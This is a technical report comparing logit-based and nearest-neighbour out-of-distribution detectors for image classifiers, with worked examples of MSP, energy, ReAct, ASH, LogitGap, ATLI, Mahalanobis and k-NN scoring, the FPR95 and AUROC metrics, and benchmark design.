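# Nearest-neighbour and logit-based out-of-distribution detection compared

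## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a trained model is in use, inputs that differ from the data the model learned from. The problem is most serious for classifiers, because a classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same kind of data and the same classes as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. In the standard image benchmarks, an OOD input is one whose true class is not among the training classes. A detector scores every input and flags those that appear to be OOD, so that a person or another program can deal with them.

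Many detectors, including the logit-based and nearest-neighbour families, are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained network without changing its weights. Logit-based detectors use the class scores at the network's output. Nearest-neighbour detectors use the network's internal representation of the input, one step before the output, and measure its distance from the stored representations of training images. Neither family is always better. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 detection methods under one protocol and found that none was best on every dataset.

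### One image on its way through the network

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs, has ten possible outputs: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. If it is given a handwritten 7, it cannot return the right answer, "none of these", because it has no such output.

The image enters the network as 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and the last layer receives a single vector $z$, called the penultimate feature. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made the case for nearest-neighbour scoring, used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The penultimate feature of this common image network has 512 entries.

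The last layer is linear. For each class $c$ it has a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and it computes the logit

$$\ell_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c.$$

Ten classes give ten logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}},$$

which are all positive and add up to 1. Suppose the handwritten 7 produces a logit of 5 for "airplane" and a logit of 1 for each of the other nine classes. Softmax gives "airplane" a probability of about 86%. That looks confident, but the formula only divides a fixed total among ten classes. The 86% means that "airplane" beats the other nine, and it can do so by a wide margin on an image that contains no airplane.

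Logit-based detectors compute their score from the logits. The simplest ones use the largest probability (MSP, here 0.86), the largest logit (MaxLogit, here 5) or the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits (the energy score, here about 5.15). Nearest-neighbour detectors use $z$ instead. They store the features of the training images in a feature bank and score the new image by the distance from $z$ to a near neighbour in the bank. If the training photographs included nothing like a pen stroke on a plain background, $z$ may lie far from everything in the bank, even if the airplane logit is high.

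Distance and logit scores can disagree because the last layer discards information. It maps 512 numbers to ten, so any change to $z$ that is orthogonal to all ten weight vectors leaves the logits unchanged. Such a change affects a distance computed from $z$ but not a logit score. However, the distance is also affected by changes that are irrelevant to the class, such as an odd background, and a detector that reacts to those will wrongly flag ID images. The algebra doesn't determine which effect is larger on real data.

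### The threshold, FPR95 and AUROC

Each detector assigns an input a single score $S(x)$. In this report, higher scores mean more ID-like, so distances are negated. The detector accepts the input as ID if $S(x)$ is at least the threshold $\lambda$ and flags it as OOD otherwise.

Sun and colleagues set the threshold $\lambda$ so that a high share of ID data, typically 95%, passes. This requires no OOD data, which helps because nobody knows in advance what OOD inputs a deployed system will meet. It also fixes the false alarms at about 5% of ID inputs, but it doesn't determine how many OOD inputs get through.

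*How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) defines FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, as the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn ID input scores higher than a randomly drawn OOD input, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%.

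A small invented example makes both concrete. Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 20 OOD images like this:

| Score | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 17 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of 6 accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, which is 95%. It also accepts three of the 20 OOD images, two with a score of 8 and one with a score of 12, so FPR95 is 3/20, or 15%. AUROC is the fraction of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image has the higher score. Each of the ten ID images at 10 scores higher than 19 OOD images, each of the nine at 6 scores higher than 17, and the one at 2 scores higher than none. That makes 190 + 153 = 343 of the 400 pairs, an AUROC of about 86%.

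AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. When Sun and colleagues tested MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as OOD inputs, it had a seemingly good AUROC of 91.25%. But its FPR95 was 59.66%, meaning that at the usual threshold it wrongly accepted that share of the house numbers as in-distribution.

Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, though this matters a good deal in practice. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with the 15% FPR95 from the example catches 85 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which is 495 false alarms, so only about one flag in seven is correct. A user who expects OOD inputs to be rare may want a very different threshold from the one FPR95 uses.

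### One name for two quantities

Researchers disagree on which class is "positive" in "false positive rate". Sun and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, arguing that machine learning conventionally gives anomalies that label. Under their convention, a 95% true positive rate means that the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs, and the false positives are the ID inputs it flags as OOD.

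These quantities can differ widely. In the table above, flagging 19 of the 20 OOD images requires a threshold just over 8. That threshold also flags ten of the 20 ID images, the nine at 6 and the one at 2, so FPR95 is 50% instead of 15% for the same detector and images.

The confusion runs through the whole field. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the same benchmark, took ID as positive, so the convention flipped between versions. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, name the two quantities separately and observe that papers cite one another while switching between them without explanation. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) takes ID as positive but reports the share of ID inputs lost when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. It therefore calls that share a false *negative* rate,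 and notes that earlier work calls it FPR@95. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, takes OOD as positive and describes FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95% of ID data is correctly classified. Taken literally, those two statements fix the rate at 5% for every detector, so the ID-positive quantity is presumably the one intended.

So an FPR95 from Sun and colleagues is not comparable with one from OpenOOD v1.5 unless someone has recomputed both in the same way. AUROC is the same under either convention, because swapping the positive class and reversing the direction of the score leaves the same pairs in the same order. In the example, it is 86% both ways. Zhang and colleagues use AUROC for their main results, so it is the safer measure for comparing papers.

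### The benchmark datasets

An OOD benchmark pairs one ID dataset, which the classifier is trained on, with several OOD datasets that share none of its classes. OpenOOD v1.5 focuses on four such pairings and divides the OOD datasets into near-OOD, which are similar to the training data or hard to distinguish from it, and far-OOD, which are clearly different from it or easy to distinguish.

| ID data | Main network | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
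|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, and CIFAR-100 has the same number in 100 classes. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that takes less compute to experiment on. For the three smaller benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K they used a publicly available pretrained network, so those results include no measure of variation between training runs. Anyone can download the trained networks from the project's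 code repository, OpenOOD (2022), and test two detectors on identical weights.

On the CIFAR benchmarks, the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also contain distinct objects, such as apples and bottles. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same parent collection. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers, surface patterns and scenery, which differ from CIFAR photographs in both meaning and low-level statistics, so the handwritten 7 is a far-OOD input. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Otherwise, a detector that correctly accepted a picture of a dog would be marked wrong.

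ImageNet's 1,000 ID classes are so varied that it is hard to say which other classes are close to them in meaning. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the OOD sets by how well detectors performed on them. They classed the two harder sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, as near-OOD. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. The far-OOD sets, which were easier, are iNaturalist (nature photographs), Textures (patterns) and OpenImage-O (general photographs).

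A finding that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect is therefore informative about resemblance on CIFAR, but on ImageNet it is true by construction and is not evidence that similarity of meaning makes detection hard. The labels have also changed over time. In 2022, Yang and colleagues defined near-OOD as a change of classes alone, and far-OOD as a change of classes together with an obvious change of visual style. For ImageNet they counted only Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far-OOD, excluding iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. A "far-OOD" average for ImageNet therefore covers different images in the two versions.

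Older papers also tended to use easy tests. Sun and colleagues evaluated their main CIFAR-10 models on SVHN, Textures, Places365 and two further scene datasets, LSUN-C and iSUN, and covered harder sets such as CIFAR-100 in a separate, smaller comparison. Zhang and colleagues observe that most OOD sets in the earlier literature would count as far-OOD by their grouping. They dropped some popular sets, including a resized version of LSUN, because visible artefacts revealed which images were OOD.

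Tuning can also distort a comparison. Some detectors have settings, such as which neighbour to measure the distance to, and several early methods were tuned on the same OOD images used to test them. OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside separate validation images for tuning, with classes that do not appear in the test. But these images still share a source with one of the test sets. That source is Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR benchmarks, where it is near-OOD, and OpenImage-O for the ImageNet benchmarks, where it is far-OOD. This may slightly help detectors with settings to tune, and on ImageNet the gain would more likely appear in the far-OOD results.

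All four benchmarks define OOD by class, so a blurred photograph of a dog still counts as ID if dogs are a training class. In their standard form, the benchmarks contain no such images, so they don't penalise a detector that flags every blurred or stylised picture. Zhang and colleagues built a "full-spectrum" variant that adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected ImageNet images to the ID side. On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods then fell by more than 10%.

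The choice of OOD set also affects FPR95 far more than the set's size does. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces an OOD set of only 655 images. Because FPR95 is a proportion, its standard error with this set is at most $\sqrt{0.25/655}$, just under 2 percentage points. As a check, the paper re-evaluated larger OOD sets on 1,000 random subsets of 655 images each, and the results had a standard deviation of 1.39 to 1.80 points. FPR95 differed by 12.7 to 16.4 points between OOD datasets.

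## Scores computed from the logits

For an input with logits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_C$, the formulas for the three basic logit scores are

$$\text{MSP} = \max_c \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad \text{MaxLogit} = \max_c \ell_c, \qquad \text{Energy} = \log \sum_j e^{\ell_j}.$$

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines energy with a minus sign, then negates it to get the detection score. In this report, "energy" means that score.

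If a three-class network produces logits of 6, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 407.1. MSP is then 403.4/407.1 = 0.991, MaxLogit is 6, and energy is ln(407.1) = 6.01. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels in the fraction, so MSP is still 0.991. MaxLogit rises to 11 and energy to 11.01.

MSP therefore keeps the gaps between the logits and discards their overall level. MaxLogit keeps the height of the top logit and discards everything else. Energy takes in all the logits, but the exponentials give most of the weight to the largest, and in the example the two smaller logits contribute only 0.01. A simple identity links the scores:

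$$\log \text{MSP} = \text{MaxLogit} - \text{Energy}.$$

Since MSP is never below $1/C$, energy exceeds MaxLogit by at most $\log C$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000.

### Why the level of the logits can help

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) found that correctly classified inputs tend to have a higher MSP than misclassified or OOD ones, and it made MSP the standard starting point. The difference can be tiny, though. Liu and colleagues ran a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN house number through a CIFAR-10 classifier. The images' MSPs were 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

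The identity above suggests that MSP loses part of the signal by subtracting energy from MaxLogit, since both tend to be higher for ID inputs. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, replacing MSP with energy cut the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.04% to 33.01%. Average AUROC rose much less, from 90.90% to 91.88%, and AUROC fell on Textures and SVHN.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that a low score indicates a rare kind of input. Ordinary training supports this only loosely. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's softmax probability, depends only on the differences between logits. Adding a constant to all of an image's logits leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't fix the level that energy measures. Whether ID images end up at a higher level than OOD images has to be tested, and the result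 can differ between networks.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2019) gives a different reason to prefer MaxLogit when there are many classes. Large datasets contain classes that look alike, and softmax divides the probability among them. Suppose a photograph of a husky gets a logit of 10 for "husky", 10 for "malamute" and 0 for "tabby cat". Its MSP is only 0.50, because the exact breed is hard to tell. An OOD image with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has an MSP of 0.94, so MSP wrongly ranks it as more in-distribution than the husky. MaxLogit ranks the two images correctly, scoring the husky 10 and the OOD image 4.

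Hendrycks and colleagues found that MSP and MaxLogit performed almost equally well on CIFAR-10, where the classes are fairly distinct, with average AUROCs of 90.08% and 90.22%. For a ResNet-50 trained on the scene collection Places365, replacing MSP with MaxLogit raised AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. It rose only from 61% to 64% on photographs of scene classes missing from the training set. MaxLogit also works for multi-label classifiers, which can give one image several labels and don't normally use softmax.

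### What the final layer ignores

The logits are linear projections of the feature $z$, so no score computed from them can depend on the part of $z$ orthogonal to every class's weight vector.

Suppose class A has weights (1, 0, 0) and class B has weights (0, 1, 0), with no bias terms. The feature vectors (6, 1, 0) and (6, 1, 50) both give logits of 6 and 1, so any score computed only from the logits is the same for both, even though the vectors are 50 units apart.

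The ignored part is often large. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has 512 feature entries and ten classes, so the ignored part has at least 502 dimensions. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 entries and 1,000 classes, which leaves at least 1,048. A base-size vision transformer has only 768 entries for the same 1,000 classes, so its final layer may ignore nothing. In that case, information is lost when the 1,000 logits are reduced to one number. Some detectors measure the ignored part directly and combine it with the logits.

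### Overconfidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks built from ReLUs and linear layers, a very common type, become more certain as an input moves away from everything they were trained on. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $\ell = Vx + a$, where $V$ has one row per class.

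As an input $x$ is scaled up to $\alpha x$ with growing $\alpha$, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha (V_k \cdot x) + a_k$, which is linear in $\alpha$. The logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit. If two classes have slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal constants, the gap between their logits is 2 at $\alpha = 10$ and 10 at $\alpha = 50$. The leading class's probability rises from 88% to 99.995% and tends to 100% as $\alpha$ grows further.

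The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical rows in $V$. Dividing the logits by a constant before softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only slows the growth in confidence. The theorem concerns softmax confidence, but the same straight lines also determine MaxLogit and energy. Both rise without limit if the largest slope is positive and fall if all slopes are negative.

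Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose class scores are weighted sums of terms that shrink with distance from stored training points. Far from all those points, every class score approaches zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal. This dependence on distance guarantees low confidence far from the training data, which the linear layers of a ReLU network do not.

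Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. The theorem shows that this kind of network has no built-in protection against overconfidence, but not how often benchmark images will cause it.

### Editing the features first: ReAct and ASH

Activation shaping is meant to remove the cause of misleading logits before the final layer computes them. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) examined the penultimate-layer features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On ID images, every entry of the feature vector had nearly the same mean activation. On OOD images from iNaturalist, the means varied far more, and some entries had sharply higher values, which can produce a large logit.

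ReAct caps each activation at a threshold $c$, replacing $z_i$ with $\min(z_i, c)$, and then computes the logits and a score from them, usually the energy score. Suppose a logit is the plain sum of three activations. An ID image with activations of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8 has a logit of 2.7, and an OOD image with activations of 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0 has a logit of 5.5. A cap of 1 leaves the ID logit at 2.7 and lowers the OOD logit to 1.5.

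Sun, Guo and Li set the cap $c$ at the 90th percentile of activations on ID data, which lowered average FPR95 from 58.41% to 31.43%. At the 65th percentile, the cap truncated ordinary activations, and FPR95 rose to 74.62%. They attribute the outsized activations to batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the mean and variance of the training data. These statistics don't fit OOD inputs, and when they recomputed them on a batch of OOD images, the activations looked normal again. But networks with two other kinds of normalisation also had erratic activations on OOD images, so batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

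Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cut from the other end. Their method, ASH, sets a large share of the feature's entries to zero, starting with the lowest, and comes in three versions. Take activations of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 10, and remove the lowest 60%:

- ASH-P leaves the survivors alone, giving 4, 3, 0, 0, 0.
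- ASH-B divides the original sum equally among them, giving 5, 5, 0, 0, 0.
- ASH-S multiplies them by $e^{s_1/s_2}$, where $s_1$ is the sum before pruning and $s_2$ the sum after it. Here the factor is $e^{10/7}$, about 4.17, which gives 16.7, 12.5, 0, 0, 0.

Most of the benefit comes from rescaling. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, average FPR95 was 58% for plain energy, 50% with ASH-P, which only prunes, and 23% with ASH-S, which also rescales. The formula suggests that rescaling helps because it enlarges ID logits more than OOD logits. If a few large entries dominate an OOD feature, the entries left after pruning hold nearly all of the sum, and the scaling factor is close to its minimum of $e$. An ID feature with more evenly spread activations gets a larger factor.

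Both papers tested only convolutional networks in which a ReLU keeps the penultimate activations non-negative, and the methods rely on this. ReAct's cap does not change a large negative entry, which can also raise a logit if its weight is negative. ASH removes the lowest values as unimportant, which makes little sense if they are strongly negative. Its ratio of sums is also not meaningful when positive and negative entries cancel. Vision transformers usually have entries of both signs because they normalise the activations before the final layer.

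Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, compared scores on six ImageNet networks, three of them transformers (ViT, Swin and Eva). They tested SCALE but not ASH. SCALE is a later method that rescales much as ASH-S does but doesn't prune. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over six OOD sets.

| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | ReAct | SCALE |
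|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8 | 80.3 | 86.1 | 90.0 | 79.5 |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0 | 66.4 | 64.3 | 63.8 | 70.7 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 56.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 86.1 | 90.4 |
| ViT | 45.2 | 39.9 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 42.3 |
| Swin | 54.2 | 47.9 | 48.7 | 46.3 | 48.8 |
| Eva | 40.9 | 36.6 | 34.8 | 33.1 | 43.8 |

SCALE didn't improve on energy for any of the transformers, as expected from the argument about signs. But ReAct helped slightly on all three, and both methods did worst on EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network. ReAct also made detection worse on ResNet-50d, although it had nearly halved FPR95 on the closely related ResNet-50. Those two results aren't directly comparable, because the average here includes two more OOD sets. The type of architecture is therefore not enough to predict whether activation shaping will help. The ID dataset also matters, since Zhang and colleagues found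 ReAct and ASH very strong on ImageNet but less competitive on CIFAR.

### Using more of the logit vector: LogitGap and ATLI

The same table shows that none of the three basic scores is best for every network. MSP had the lowest FPR95 on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3 and Eva, and MaxLogit on the rest. Shijo and colleagues explain this by how each score depends on the logits below the top one. With the top logit held fixed, raising another logit increases energy, leaves MaxLogit unchanged and lowers MSP. Which score works best therefore depends on whether a network's other logits tend to be higher on ID or on OOD images.

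Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The top logit averaged 9.02 on ID images and 5.51 on SVHN, while the other logits averaged −0.12 and 0.84. Their score, LogitGap, uses both differences. With the logits sorted so that $\ell_{(1)}$ is the largest, it is the average distance from the top logit to the next $N-1$:

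$$\text{LogitGap} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j=2}^{N} \left(\ell_{(1)} - \ell_{(j)}\right).$$

For logits of 6, 1 and 0 with $N = 3$, LogitGap is (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5. LogitGap weights all the gaps equally, whereas MSP depends mostly on the smallest ones. Logits of 6, 5 and −5 give an MSP of 0.73 and a LogitGap of 6, while 6, 3 and 3 give an MSP of 0.91 and a LogitGap of 3, so the two scores rank these inputs in opposite orders. The lowest logits overlap heavily between ID and OOD images, so Liang and colleagues exclude them by setting $N$ to 20% of the number of classes. An adaptive version chooses $N$ using at most 100 ID images and artificial OOD features, made by blending ID features and adding noise.

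LogitGap discards some of the same information as MSP. Liang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of softmax with two logit vectors, (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50), which both have an MSP of 0.70. But their LogitGap scores are also almost identical, at about 1.54, because the vectors differ mainly by roughly the same amount in every logit, and both scores ignore such a shift. The paper's theorem that LogitGap has a false positive rate no higher than MSP's is also of limited use. It requires dividing the logits by more than $2(C-1)$ before softmax, or 1,998 for ImageNet, and with a divisor that large, MSP ranks inputs almost exactly as the average gap over all classes would.

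The experiments are better evidence. Liang and colleagues used CLIP, a network that matches images to text and can therefore classify images by class name. They tested it with ImageNet's classes and three difficult OOD sets. Adaptive LogitGap had an average AUROC of 79.41%, compared with 77.15% for CLIP's version of MSP, 76.96% for MaxLogit and 74.80% for energy. Its advantage was small on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, at 90.62% compared with 90.00% for energy.

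In that CIFAR-10 test, MSP had an FPR95 of 37.17% and energy had 48.25%, the opposite order from what Liu and colleagues found. The two results may measure different things, because Liang and colleagues define a false positive as an accepted OOD image in one place and as a rejected ID image in another. They followed the OpenOOD protocol, whose current version uses the second definition.

Whereas LogitGap always subtracts the lower logits, ATLI, the method that Shijo and colleagues propose, decides separately for each network which of them to use and whether to add or subtract them:

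$$\text{ATLI} = \tilde\ell_{(1)} + \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} s_i\, \tilde\ell_{(i)}.$$

Here $\tilde\ell_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest logit, standardised by its mean and standard deviation on training images. The set $M$ contains the 10% of ranks that best separate training images from artificial OOD examples, and $s_i$ is +1 if the logit at that rank is higher on average for training images than for the artificial examples and −1 if it is lower. Half of the artificial examples are equal blends of two training images from different classes. The other half are unlikely features drawn from a single Gaussian distribution fitted to the training features.

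Averaged over the six networks, ATLI had an FPR95 of 47.78%, compared with 54.51% for MaxLogit and 50.45% for GEN. GEN, a score based on the largest softmax probabilities, was the strongest competitor on this measure. ATLI had the lowest FPR95 on every network except MobileNetV3, where plain energy did better. Its average AUROC was 86.86%, barely above the 86.66% of ViM, which also uses the features. Results depend on the artificial examples, and with the Gaussian ones alone, AUROC on ResNet-50d dropped to 51.43%, close to chance. Neither the ATLI experiments nor these LogitGap experiments included a nearest-neighbour detector, so the gains are over other logit scores and a few feature-based methods.

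### Computation and storage

Logit scores are popular largely because they add little computation. A ResNet-50 performs about four billion multiplications to classify one image. Energy then adds 1,000 exponentials and a logarithm, while MaxLogit only finds the largest of 1,000 numbers. The three basic scores have no settings to tune apart from the detection threshold.

The refinements need little extra computation or memory. ReAct stores one number, the cap. ASH needs a pruning percentage but no statistics from the training data, and it has to find the largest activations among a few thousand. Classifying with the unedited feature also requires running the final layer a second time, which takes a small fraction of the whole network's computation. LogitGap sorts the logits and needs a value for $N$. ATLI has the longest set-up, but its performance hardly changed when Shijo and colleagues reduced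 the number of training images used for it from 100,000 to 1,000. Afterwards, it keeps only a few hundred numbers. None of these methods has to keep the training images or their features, so their memory use doesn't grow with the training set.

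## The nearest-neighbour score

Nearest-neighbour detectors compare the feature vector $z$ with the features of the training images and make few assumptions about how those features are distributed. They were partly a reaction to the Mahalanobis detector, which models each class as a Gaussian distribution.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the training features of each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$. They then pool all the deviations from the class means into one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely features spread in each direction. The score of a new feature is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest mean:

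$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance scales distance in each direction by the features' usual spread. Suppose the features have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, with no correlation between them. A feature 2 units from the mean has the same Euclidean distance in either direction, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 4/4 = 1 in the wide direction, which is ordinary, and 4/0.25 = 16 in the narrow one, which is rare.

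The method assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Under this assumption, every class's log density contains the same term, $-\tfrac{1}{2} z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$. This term cancels in the class probabilities, leaving an expression linear in $z$, as in a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues use this link to justify the assumption, concluding that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. But while Gaussian features with a shared covariance lead to the softmax form, a softmax layer can also separate classes of many other shapes. The derivation is more useful for showing what the detector adds, since the Mahalanobis distance keeps the term that cancels in softmax.

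As further support, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean, by Mahalanobis distance, and matched softmax accuracy. This shows that the means and covariance separate the classes well. It gives little information about the sparse outer parts of each class's feature distribution, which hardly affect accuracy but matter a great deal for OOD detection.

With a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the OOD set, the plain Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 45.49%, compared with 67.53% for MSP. Two additions lowered it to 3.58% and account for much of the improvement over MSP. One slightly alters the input image to raise its score, and the other takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples.

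Sun and colleagues used the Henze–Zirkler test for multidimensional data to check whether each class's features are Gaussian, and rejected the assumption at the 5% level. With enough images, such a test rejects the assumption even when the deviations are small, so the result doesn't show that these deviations make the detector less accurate.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, give better evidence because they measured the deviations and detection performance together. They use only the penultimate feature, as most recent work does. They compared two ImageNet transformers, a SwinV2-B with 87.1% accuracy and a ViT with 84.5%. The SwinV2-B was worse at detection despite its higher accuracy, with an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO compared with 31.3% for the ViT.

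The SwinV2-B's features also fitted the Gaussian model much less well than the ViT's. In 1,024 dimensions, Gaussian features of one class should all have nearly the same length, but the SwinV2-B's varied widely. Its class covariances differed more from the shared covariance. On a measure that is zero when all classes have the same covariance, the SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and the ViT 0.05. Scaling the features to unit length reduced the SwinV2-B's score to 0.12. The Gaussian model can evidently be a good approximation, but how good depends on the network.

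### From class means to stored features

Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid the problem by keeping the training features instead of fitting a distribution to them. Even if a class is curved, lopsided or split into several groups, an image in any part of it still has close neighbours.

Researchers were already comparing a network's features with stored neighbours before 2022. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) found the nearest training images at each layer of a network and treated a prediction as reliable if their labels agreed. *CSI* (2020) scored an image by combining the length of its feature vector with its cosine similarity to the nearest training image. It used features from contrastive training, which teaches a network to place altered copies of the same image close together.

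*Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen, 2020) took features from a ResNet trained on ImageNet and scored each image by its average squared distance to its nearest neighbours among the normal training images. In the main test, one CIFAR-10 class counted as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The average AUROC was 92.5%, compared with 90.1% for the best competing method, which trained a network to recognise how an image had been rotated or shifted.

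Sun and colleagues describe their 2022 paper as the first to demonstrate nearest-neighbour distance for OOD detection. Given this history, the claim holds only in a narrow sense. They distinguish their task from anomaly detection because their network must also classify the ID images into several classes. Their contribution was to apply the distance to an ordinary classifier's features and test it at ImageNet scale.

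Kuan and Mueller (2022) independently proposed much the same detector in *Back to the Basics* and wrote that they were unsure why recent studies had overlooked it. In their experiments, dropping the Gaussian model didn't always help. Neighbour distance had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis distance for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set (80.41% against 69.88%), but a lower one for a ResNet-50 trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with MNIST digits as the OOD set (94.50% against 99.65%).

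They also tested the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. On the CIFAR-100 network it reached 83.44%, better than neighbour distance, even though the Gaussian model fits imperfectly and neighbour distance assumes no particular shape for the data.

### The algorithm

The version by Sun and colleagues works as follows.

1. Pass every training image through the trained network once and take its penultimate feature $z_i$. Divide it by its length to get $u_i = z_i / \lVert z_i \rVert$, and store the result. The $n$ stored vectors form the feature bank.
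2. Pass the test image through the same network and scale its feature in the same way, giving $u = z / \lVert z \rVert$.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from $u$ to the stored features and find the $k$-th smallest, $r_k(u)$.
4. Use $S(x) = -r_k(u)$ as the score and compare it with the threshold $\lambda$.

The scaling places every feature on a sphere of radius 1, so only a feature's direction matters. If the angle between two features is $\theta$, their distance is $2\sin(\theta/2)$, which runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions.

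The bank contains no class labels, so the score doesn't depend on which class or classes a test image's neighbours come from. Labels still matter indirectly, because training the classifier on them draws images of the same class together. The method also avoids inverting a covariance matrix, which Sun and colleagues note can be numerically unstable.

Setting the threshold requires only ID data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the $k$-th neighbour distance of every reference feature and sorts the distances. With 50,000 features and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the 47,500th smallest distance. If the reference features are the bank itself, each one must be left out of its own search, or it will count as its own nearest neighbour at distance zero. The network was also trained on those images, so their features may be more tightly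 grouped than those of new ID images. A threshold set on them could then flag more than 5% of new ID inputs, so held-out ID images are a safer choice.

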